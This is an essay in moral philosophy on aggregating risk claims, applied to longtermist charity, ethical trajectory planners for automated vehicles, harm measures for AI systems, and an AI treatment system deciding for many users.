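The dispute has consequences for charity. Longtermists think we have compelling moral reason to improve the prospects of people in the very far future, because the expected good is astronomically large. In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Moreno (2022) points out that this argument assumes we can add up different people's welfare. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran argues that longtermism conflicts with plausible scepticism about aggregation.

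According to Francis, Curran had already made this point in 2022 with a case about small chances of benefiting future generations. The usual ex ante and ex post views both seem to favour people who face near-certain harm now. If Francis is right that small risks of death are always relevant, the agreement between these views no longer settles whom to favour.

People have also argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that contractualists should fund malaria prevention before trying to reduce the risk of human extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that the same money could either buy bed nets for 1,000 children, lowering each child's risk of death by one in 500, or lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, reducing the extinction risk would save eight lives on average, compared with two for the nets.

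On the ex ante view, each child has a claim of 2, and everyone else has a claim of 0.000001, so we should buy the nets. We should also buy them on the ex post view, because they have an 86 percent chance of saving at least one child, while the other project has a one in a billion chance of saving anybody.

One reply is that this reasoning doesn't especially favour malaria prevention. Nobody knows which child a net will save, and a claim of 2 is far weaker than that of a hospital patient who is certain to die without an operation. If the same money would pay for the operation, the ex ante view implies that we should save one patient instead of two children. Frick's comparison of HIV treatment and prevention raised the same difficulty.

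Francis's view supports a different reply. The children and everybody else face some risk of death, so all their claims are relevant. The claims add up to 2,000 for the nets and 8,000 for reducing the risk of extinction. On these figures, we should reduce the risk of extinction, even without considering future generations.

Future generations may not add much to a contractualist's total. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, and it is hard to see who could have a claim to be born. Zameska's view that we owe justification only to actual people would leave them out. But some future people will exist whatever we do, and buried nuclear waste might poison some of them. On Francis's view, their small risks count, and enough of their claims could outweigh certain deaths today.

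Accepting this view would also make charities rely much more on estimates that nobody can check. If the money lowered the risk of extinction by only one in ten billion, it would save 0.8 lives on average, and Francis's view would favour the nets again. The usual ex ante view favours the nets either way.

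## Automated vehicles and AI agents that decide for many people

An automated vehicle has to act on its risk estimates at once, whereas a charity can debate a small probability for months. If the vehicle gives a cyclist more room, it moves closer to oncoming traffic, which lowers the cyclist's risk but raises someone else's. Human drivers make this trade-off mostly by instinct, but for a machine, somebody has to write down how to compare the risks.

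Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, did this for a trajectory planner, the software that plans a vehicle's path over the next few seconds. They wanted it to distribute collision risk fairly among everyone on the road.

### How the planner compares risks

At each time step, the planner generates many possible trajectories, estimates how each would affect every road user nearby, and picks one. Geisslinger and colleagues' *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021) contrasts this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless a bystander diverts it. The trolley follows a set course if nobody intervenes, but the planner computes all its trajectories in the same way, so none of them counts as not intervening.

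In the 2022 preprint, a road user's risk from a possible collision is p × H, the probability of the collision multiplied by the harm it would do her. A neural network predicts where other people will go, and the planner calculates p from the spread of those predictions. H runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the probability of a serious injury in American crash data. It increases with the sudden change in speed that a road user A would undergo in a collision with B:

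Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) · √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 · v(A) · v(B) · cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a car collides with a truck ten times as heavy, the car's speed changes ten times as much as the truck's. The model treats pedestrians and cyclists separately because they have no vehicle around them, and it ignores age and gender. Since a near miss with a cyclist can last several moments, the planner uses the largest value of p × H along the trajectory as the cyclist's risk.

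The planner rejects any trajectory above a maximum acceptable risk unless it has no better option. For example, it will stay behind a cyclist if overtaking is too dangerous. The limit can't be zero, because then the vehicle could never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and it is much like the moral gridlock that Fried describes.

Among the remaining trajectories, the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress towards the destination. It calculates the cost of the risk from four principles:

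- The Bayes principle counts the average of everyone's risks.
- The equality principle counts the average difference between two people's risks.
- The maximin principle counts the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risks of people who are themselves responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

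Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They gave the principles equal weights but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the vehicle. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. The risks to people outside the vehicle, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the vehicle's own risks were similar.

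In the simulated accidents, people outside the vehicle suffered about the same total harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They may be right, but that leaves the planner's own risk estimates, rather than injuries, as the main evidence for it. According to a 2023 press release on Presseportal, the Technical University of Munich had so far tested the planner only in simulation, but was planning road tests with its research vehicle EDGAR.

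### Prospects, outcomes and a strange preference for equality

The planner measures claims mostly ex ante. It calculates each person's risk as a prospect, using the software's estimates before anything happens, much as Frick would. But the Bayes principle then aggregates these prospects by averaging them over everybody. None of the four principles requires finding the person with the strongest ex ante claim. The maximum acceptable risk comes closest to a non-aggregative rule, because however many people would gain from a trajectory, it may not exceed the limit while a safer trajectory is available.

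The equality principle can lead the planner to increase one person's risk without helping anyone. Suppose two road users have risks of 0.01 and 0.03 on one trajectory, and both have a risk of 0.03 on another. On the first, the average and the difference are both 0.02, so with equal weights the cost is 0.04. On the second, the average is 0.03 and the difference is zero, so the cost is 0.03. If nothing else differs, the planner will choose the second, which triples one person's risk. Frick would object because this makes someone's prospects worse for no one's benefit. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject ex ante Pareto for the sake of whoever ends up worse off, but the second trajectory doesn't help that person either.

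The maximin principle considers outcomes but ignores how likely they are, unlike the averaging version of the ex post view. Suppose one trajectory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a cyclist, with a harm of 0.8, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a driver, with a harm of 0.3. The driver's risk is about 37 times the cyclist's, so the ex ante and ex post views both favour endangering the cyclist. But if γ is 1, the maximin principle adds 0.8 to the cost of the first trajectory and 0.3 to the cost of the second. These figures are much larger than the other terms in the cost, so the planner endangers the driver. A higher γ makes them smaller, because harms are less than 1, but γ would have to be about 35 to reverse this choice.

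Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner's use of ethical principles. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise the objection in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*: some of the principles are out of context and can directly oppose each other. The principles conflict in the case of the cyclist and the driver, where the Bayes principle favours one trajectory and the maximin principle favours the other.

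Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to a future social consensus. Kirchmair and Paulo also want the public to decide how self-driving cars should handle moral dilemmas, according to *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review of their book. But a vote on the weights would partly decide whether to judge by prospects or by outcomes, and most voters would not realize this.

### Whose estimate of the risk

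Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticize the planner for estimating everyone's risk from the vehicle's own point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower car through its blind spot and cuts in ahead of it. The planner has the automated car's exact path, so it calculates a low risk, but the other driver may be alarmed when a car suddenly appears in front of her.

They therefore built a planner that also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the vehicle will do. They ran it on 683 simulated scenarios in three versions, which minimised the vehicle's risk from its own perspective (selfish), the risk from the other road users' perspective (altruistic), or the average of the two. Compared with the selfish version, the averaging version increased the vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic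 version did worst overall because it put the vehicle in so much danger. When two lanes merged, the averaging version took a narrow gap if the other drivers could easily predict its path. Otherwise, it slowed down and waited for a larger one.

The results are promising but limited. The other road users again didn't react, the researchers set the uncertainty by hand, and the percentages refer to calculated risk rather than crashes. Tolksdorf and colleagues correctly say that the earlier planner uses only its own predictions. But they go too far in saying that it ignores how a collision can be worse for one party than for the other, since its harm formula accounts for the difference between a car and a truck.

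Their approach resembles Francis's proposal to describe people in ways that match their own assessments of the risk. It is less clear that the other driver's uncertainty should affect her claim. If she might swerve in surprise, cutting in endangers her. If the vehicle were able to predict with certainty that she would drive straight on, she could complain about the fright, but not about a risk of injury.

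Li and Okhrin's *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) trains a vehicle by trial and error, using a risk measure based on the one in the 2023 planner. The vehicle learns to drive as well as it can while keeping its expected total risk below a limit, with extra practice on rare, dangerous moments. Li and Okhrin report that their method reduces risk compared with others and that the vehicle still drives well. But a limit on total risk doesn't determine who bears it, so one cyclist could face most of the risk as long as the rest of the drive was safe enough.

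### Harm to one person and harm to many

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, propose a more general measure for AI systems. They compare a person's actual utility with what she would have had under an alternative, but they don't count any loss above a default level that she could reasonably expect. If the default is d, an act that leaves her with u when she could have had u′ does her a harm of

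max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

provided the act caused the difference. To deal with uncertainty, one can multiply the harm in each possible situation by its probability and add up the results.

In one of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would either cure her completely (1) or kill her (0). If the risk of death is 1 in 1,000, surgery has an expected utility of 0.999. But if she is used to the medication and we set the default at 0.5, the medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.0005, so minimising harm means choosing the medication. The likely cure doesn't count in surgery's favour because, on this measure, gains can't offset harms.

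In Frick's vaccine case, this measure can lead to a different verdict from his, even for a single child. The verdict depends on the default, so whoever sets the default in such a system determines which vaccine the child should get. If the default is life with a paralysed leg, Vaccine 1 does no harm and Vaccine 2 has an expected harm of 0.008, so Ann should get Vaccine 1. If the default is full health, Vaccine 1 has an expected harm of about 2, and she should get Vaccine 2.

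Researchers also disagree about what to compare an outcome with when measuring harm. Suppose one treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80 percent and kills the rest. A fifth of patients die either way, but doctors prefer the first treatment. Beckers and colleagues calculate that the first treatment harms 16 percent of patients, because they would have survived with the second, and that the second harms 20 percent. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare each treatment with no treatment and calculate that the first harms no one and the second harms 10 percent. They object that Beckers and colleagues' measure compares a treatment with the best possible action in every situation. No doctor could know which action that was, so their objection resembles Frick's reply to those who judge choices by what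 we would do with full information.

Beckers and colleagues don't think we can simply add up everyone's expected harm, and a companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), makes the same point. We feel differently about a policy that will harm 1,000 people out of 100,000 if those people all belong to one poor minority than if chance picks them. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a fixed penalty when the average harm to a group is too far above the average for everybody. Someone has to list the protected groups in advance, but a group may be a single person.

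Since the penalty depends on expected harm, it works much like Frick's priority for identified victims. If a policy is sure to kill one known person in a population of a million, her expected harm is far above average and the penalty applies. If it kills one person at random, everyone's expected harm is the same and there is no penalty. If every policy singles somebody out, the penalty cancels and the policies are compared by adding up harms.

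Beckers and colleagues also consider weighting probabilities as people do in practice. Suppose a trip at the speed limit has a one in a million risk of a fatal accident, and driving at 80 percent of the limit halves that risk. Most people want a driverless car that drives at the limit. Beckers and colleagues reproduce this preference by treating such small probabilities as zero. They explain Norcross's headache example in a similar way. On their account, people ignore the risk of driving to a pharmacy because driving is familiar, but exaggerate an equal risk from poisonous gas, so their judgments are not really inconsistent.

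This may well explain how people react, but it is a poor rule for a manufacturer. A passenger can reasonably disregard a one in a million risk on her way to work, but a manufacturer whose cars make a million trips a day takes that risk a million times a day. If its cars drive at the limit, they will kill about one person a day instead of one every two days, so treating the risk as zero means ignoring about 180 extra deaths a year.

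### Acting for one user or for all of them

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls a closely related difficulty the Moral Proxy Problem. An artificial agent such as a self-driving car or a robot nurse makes decisions on behalf of people, but it is often unclear which people. It might act for its user, who would otherwise have made the decision, or for a designer or regulator who controls all copies of the agent at once. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a post for LSE, Thoma notes that whom the agent acts for matters even when the copies don't affect one another.

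Thoma gives the example of a rescue centre with a single team. The team can save one person for certain at Accident 1, or go to Accident 2, where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Many people would choose Accident 1 to be sure of saving someone, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices in advance. Always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people, while always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks the designer would be unreasonably cautious to insist on Accident 1.

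Her argument is about caution, and she largely sets aside how the risks are distributed among people. The conflict takes a different form if we compare claims. The person in Accident 1 has a claim of 1,000, because she will certainly live if the team comes and certainly die if it doesn't. Each person in Accident 2 has a claim of 500. So an ex ante theorist sends the team to Accident 1 even without being cautious.

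Before anyone knows who will be in which accident, the same view favours the opposite policy. If all you know is that you will be one of the four victims, your chance of survival is 25 percent if the team always goes to Accident 1 and 37.5 percent if it always goes to Accident 2, so everyone would choose the second policy. A human dispatcher who followed it would still have to justify each decision to the person left behind, and could not do so under Frick's Decomposition Test. But if software sends the team, the only human act may be the designer's decision to install it, which everyone had reason to accept.

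This inference goes beyond what Thoma argues. It raises the same problem for the Decomposition Test as the machine that experiments on people without further help does. An ex ante theorist could avoid this problem only by treating each of the program's decisions as if somebody had made it on the spot.

Thoma sees drawbacks in framing the choice from either the user's side or the designer's. The user's side allows for reasonable disagreement about risk, and a designer could let users choose their own risk settings. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only across thousands of cases they will never see. But the designer controls all the copies, and if each one is cautious, more people will almost certainly die. Thoma doesn't say which framing is right in general, but she argues that an agent can't use both, because they sometimes require different designs.

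### One treatment for a million users

Suppose a million people with infected hands use an AI system that chooses their treatment. The safe treatment cures the infection but leaves every user with an injury as bad as a broken finger, a loss of 1. The risky treatment cures users completely but gives each an independent one in a million risk of death, a loss of 1,000. If the system gives everyone the risky treatment, the chance that at least one user dies is about 63 percent.

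The system could measure claims in four main ways. It could use prospects based on its beliefs, as Frick does, or prospects based on objective chances, as Steuwer does. It could also average the largest loss over the possible outcomes, or follow Francis's combination of the ex ante and ex post views. The table also includes a version in which exactly one user has a gene that makes the risky treatment fatal, nobody knows who, and the system has to give everyone the same treatment.

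| How the system measures claims | One user | A million users, independent risks | A million users, one unknown carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospects by belief | Risky | Risky | Risky |
| Prospects by objective chance | Risky | Risky | Safe |
| Outcomes | Risky | Safe | Safe |
| Francis's combination | Risky | Risky | Risky |

These verdicts are inferences from what the philosophers say about vaccines, lotteries and roulette wheels. For the versions in the top and bottom rows, each user has an expected loss of 0.001 from the risky treatment and 1 from the safe one, so nobody has a claim against the risky treatment. For the outcome version, whoever dies would otherwise have had only the minor injury, so her net loss is 999. With independent risks, the strongest claim against the risky treatment is therefore about 631, versus 1 against the safe treatment. If there is a carrier, she is already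 certain to die if everyone gets the risky treatment, so her claim is 999 by objective chance too.

In Thoma's examples, the designer accepts more risk than a cautious user would, because good and bad luck even out over many cases. A designer who judges claims by outcomes instead accepts less risk as the number of users grows. If the system let users choose their own risk settings and all of them asked for the risky treatment, this designer would have to overrule them all.

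### One system or a million copies

The outcome version rules out the risky treatment once there are slightly more than 1,000 users. So 1,000 copies of a program that each decided for 1,000 users would all choose the risky treatment, while a single system deciding for all one million users would choose the safe one. As with the Californian counties, the choice depends on how the population is divided, but dividing it between copies of a program is much easier than redrawing county borders.

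It may be unclear how many agents there are. Thoma mentions that the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has asked where one artificial agent ends and another begins. A million phones might each run a copy of one program, or they might all send queries to one server. It would be strange if moving the program from the phones to a server meant that a million people had to suffer an injury.

When the risks are independent and chancy, the versions based on prospects have no trouble with this. Neither does Francis's, since nobody has an ex ante claim against the risky treatment, however the company divides the users. But a system that follows any of these versions may still impose many small risks on the same bystander for other people's benefit, as the painkiller drivers do to Carl. A network of vehicles could avoid this by keeping a running total of the risk it imposes on each person who lives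 along its routes. Li and Okhrin's limit wouldn't prevent the problem, because it applies to the driving as a whole.

Objective chances are more troublesome when one user has the fatal gene. Each group of 1,000 has only a one in 1,000 chance of including her. If each copy discounts her claim for that reason, it comes to 0.999, slightly less than 1, so every copy chooses the risky treatment even though one system would have chosen the safe one. If the copies don't discount her claim, they all choose the safe treatment, but a copy with a single user would also have to injure that user because of a one in a million probability that he has the gene.

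### Account numbers and blood samples

How the system describes its users also matters. Suppose it stores their accounts in one database and their anonymous blood samples in another, and can't match them. The sample database shows that sample 7,731 carries the fatal gene. The risky treatment then has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the user with any given account number, but it is certain to kill "the user who gave sample 7,731".

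Under the belief version, the system chooses the risky treatment if it calculates claims by account number and the safe one if it calculates them by sample number. Frege's puzzle about names and descriptions could arise in software this way, and a programmer might unknowingly settle it by choosing which database to search.

The outcome version and Steuwer's both avoid this, but a programmer who followed Steuwer would have to specify which physical facts count as settled, which wouldn't be easy.

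Under Francis's rule about descriptions, the system may use account numbers if its users have as much information as it does. But the rule doesn't cover unequal information, and an AI system will often have information that its users lack. The rule therefore doesn't apply in many of the situations where people would most want to use such a system.

### When the system learns who is at risk

Now suppose the system can match the samples to the accounts and give users different treatments. Every version then favours searching. The carrier will get the safe treatment and everyone else the risky one. Assessed before the search, this reduces each user's expected loss from 0.001 to 0.000001.

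If everyone has to get the same treatment, the belief version and Francis's version both favor the risky treatment until the system finds the carrier, and the safe one afterward. As with the opaque boxes, this gives everyone an ex ante claim against looking for the carrier, so a designer who follows either version seems to have a reason to build a system that doesn't look.

A system that constantly receives new data would also have a reason to act before it learned who the carrier was, like someone who accepts the villain's offer at noon. We could require it to decide as if it had already searched its records, but no ex ante claim would support that rule, just as none would support testing the children.

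By contrast, adding the carrier's name to the system's information makes no difference to the outcome version or to Steuwer's, provided that information already included the fact that somebody had the gene. Discovering the gene does change the verdict on Steuwer's version, since the earlier evidence might have suggested that the deaths were a matter of chance. This change is easier to defend because the new information concerns how the treatment kills, not just whom it kills.

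### When every option might kill someone

In practice the safe treatment would probably also have some risk of death, say one in ten million. This is no problem for the belief version, because each user's expected loss is now 1.0001 from the safe treatment and still 0.001 from the risky one.

The outcome version gives stranger results. It still chooses the risky treatment for one user and the safe one for a million. But with a billion users, both treatments are practically certain to kill somebody. Someone killed by the risky treatment has a net loss of 999, because she would otherwise have had a minor injury, while someone killed by the safe treatment loses 1,000, because she would otherwise have been completely well. The strongest claim is now against the safe treatment, so the system switches back to the risky one.

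That may be the right treatment, but this isn't a good reason for choosing it. We should expect 1,000 deaths from the risky treatment and 100 from the safe one, and the outcome version ignores the extra 900. To include them, it would have to consider more than the worst-off person's claim, which in such large groups would mean adding up a great many claims.

The planner's maximin principle has a similar weakness, because the planner predicts positions with a normal distribution, which gives no position a probability of exactly zero. A pedestrian on the pavement might always step into the road, so almost every trajectory past her carries some chance of serious harm. The principle therefore gives little basis for choosing between these trajectories unless a programmer decides which possibilities to ignore.

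Steuwer's version faces the same difficulty here as with new vaccines, because a system that treats patients or drives through traffic will rarely have enough information to establish whether a hidden fact already determines who will be harmed.

Francis's version avoids paralysis. But nearly everything an AI system does involves some risk of death for everyone, so hardly any claim would be too trivial to count. Unless someone is known to face a grave danger, the system would mostly add up expected losses, like an ordinary utilitarian program. To avoid this, the programmer would have to separate the trivial part of each claim from the part that comes from the risk of death, for every possible effect of every action.

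### Treating users separately

Given these difficulties, the belief version seems the best starting point for a system that can treat its users separately. The system can calculate the figures it needs, and the number of copies of the program doesn't matter. The belief version's worst feature, its preference for ignorance, disappears when the system can use what it learns about one person without changing how it treats anyone else. The designer must still keep track of bystanders who bear repeated risks, and must not let the system ignore a known danger just because two databases don't match.

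The belief version is much harder to recommend when everyone has to get the same treatment and the system's evidence shows that one of them is doomed. Steuwer's version and the outcome version then protect the carrier, while the belief version lets her die because nobody has identified her. A designer could add a special rule that gives a victim whose fate is already settled a full claim even if the system can't identify her. But the rule would have to specify how probable it must be, on the system's evidence, that there is such a victim. If it required near certainty, the 1,000 copies would again do separately what one system may not do, since on each copy's evidence the carrier would probably be in another group.
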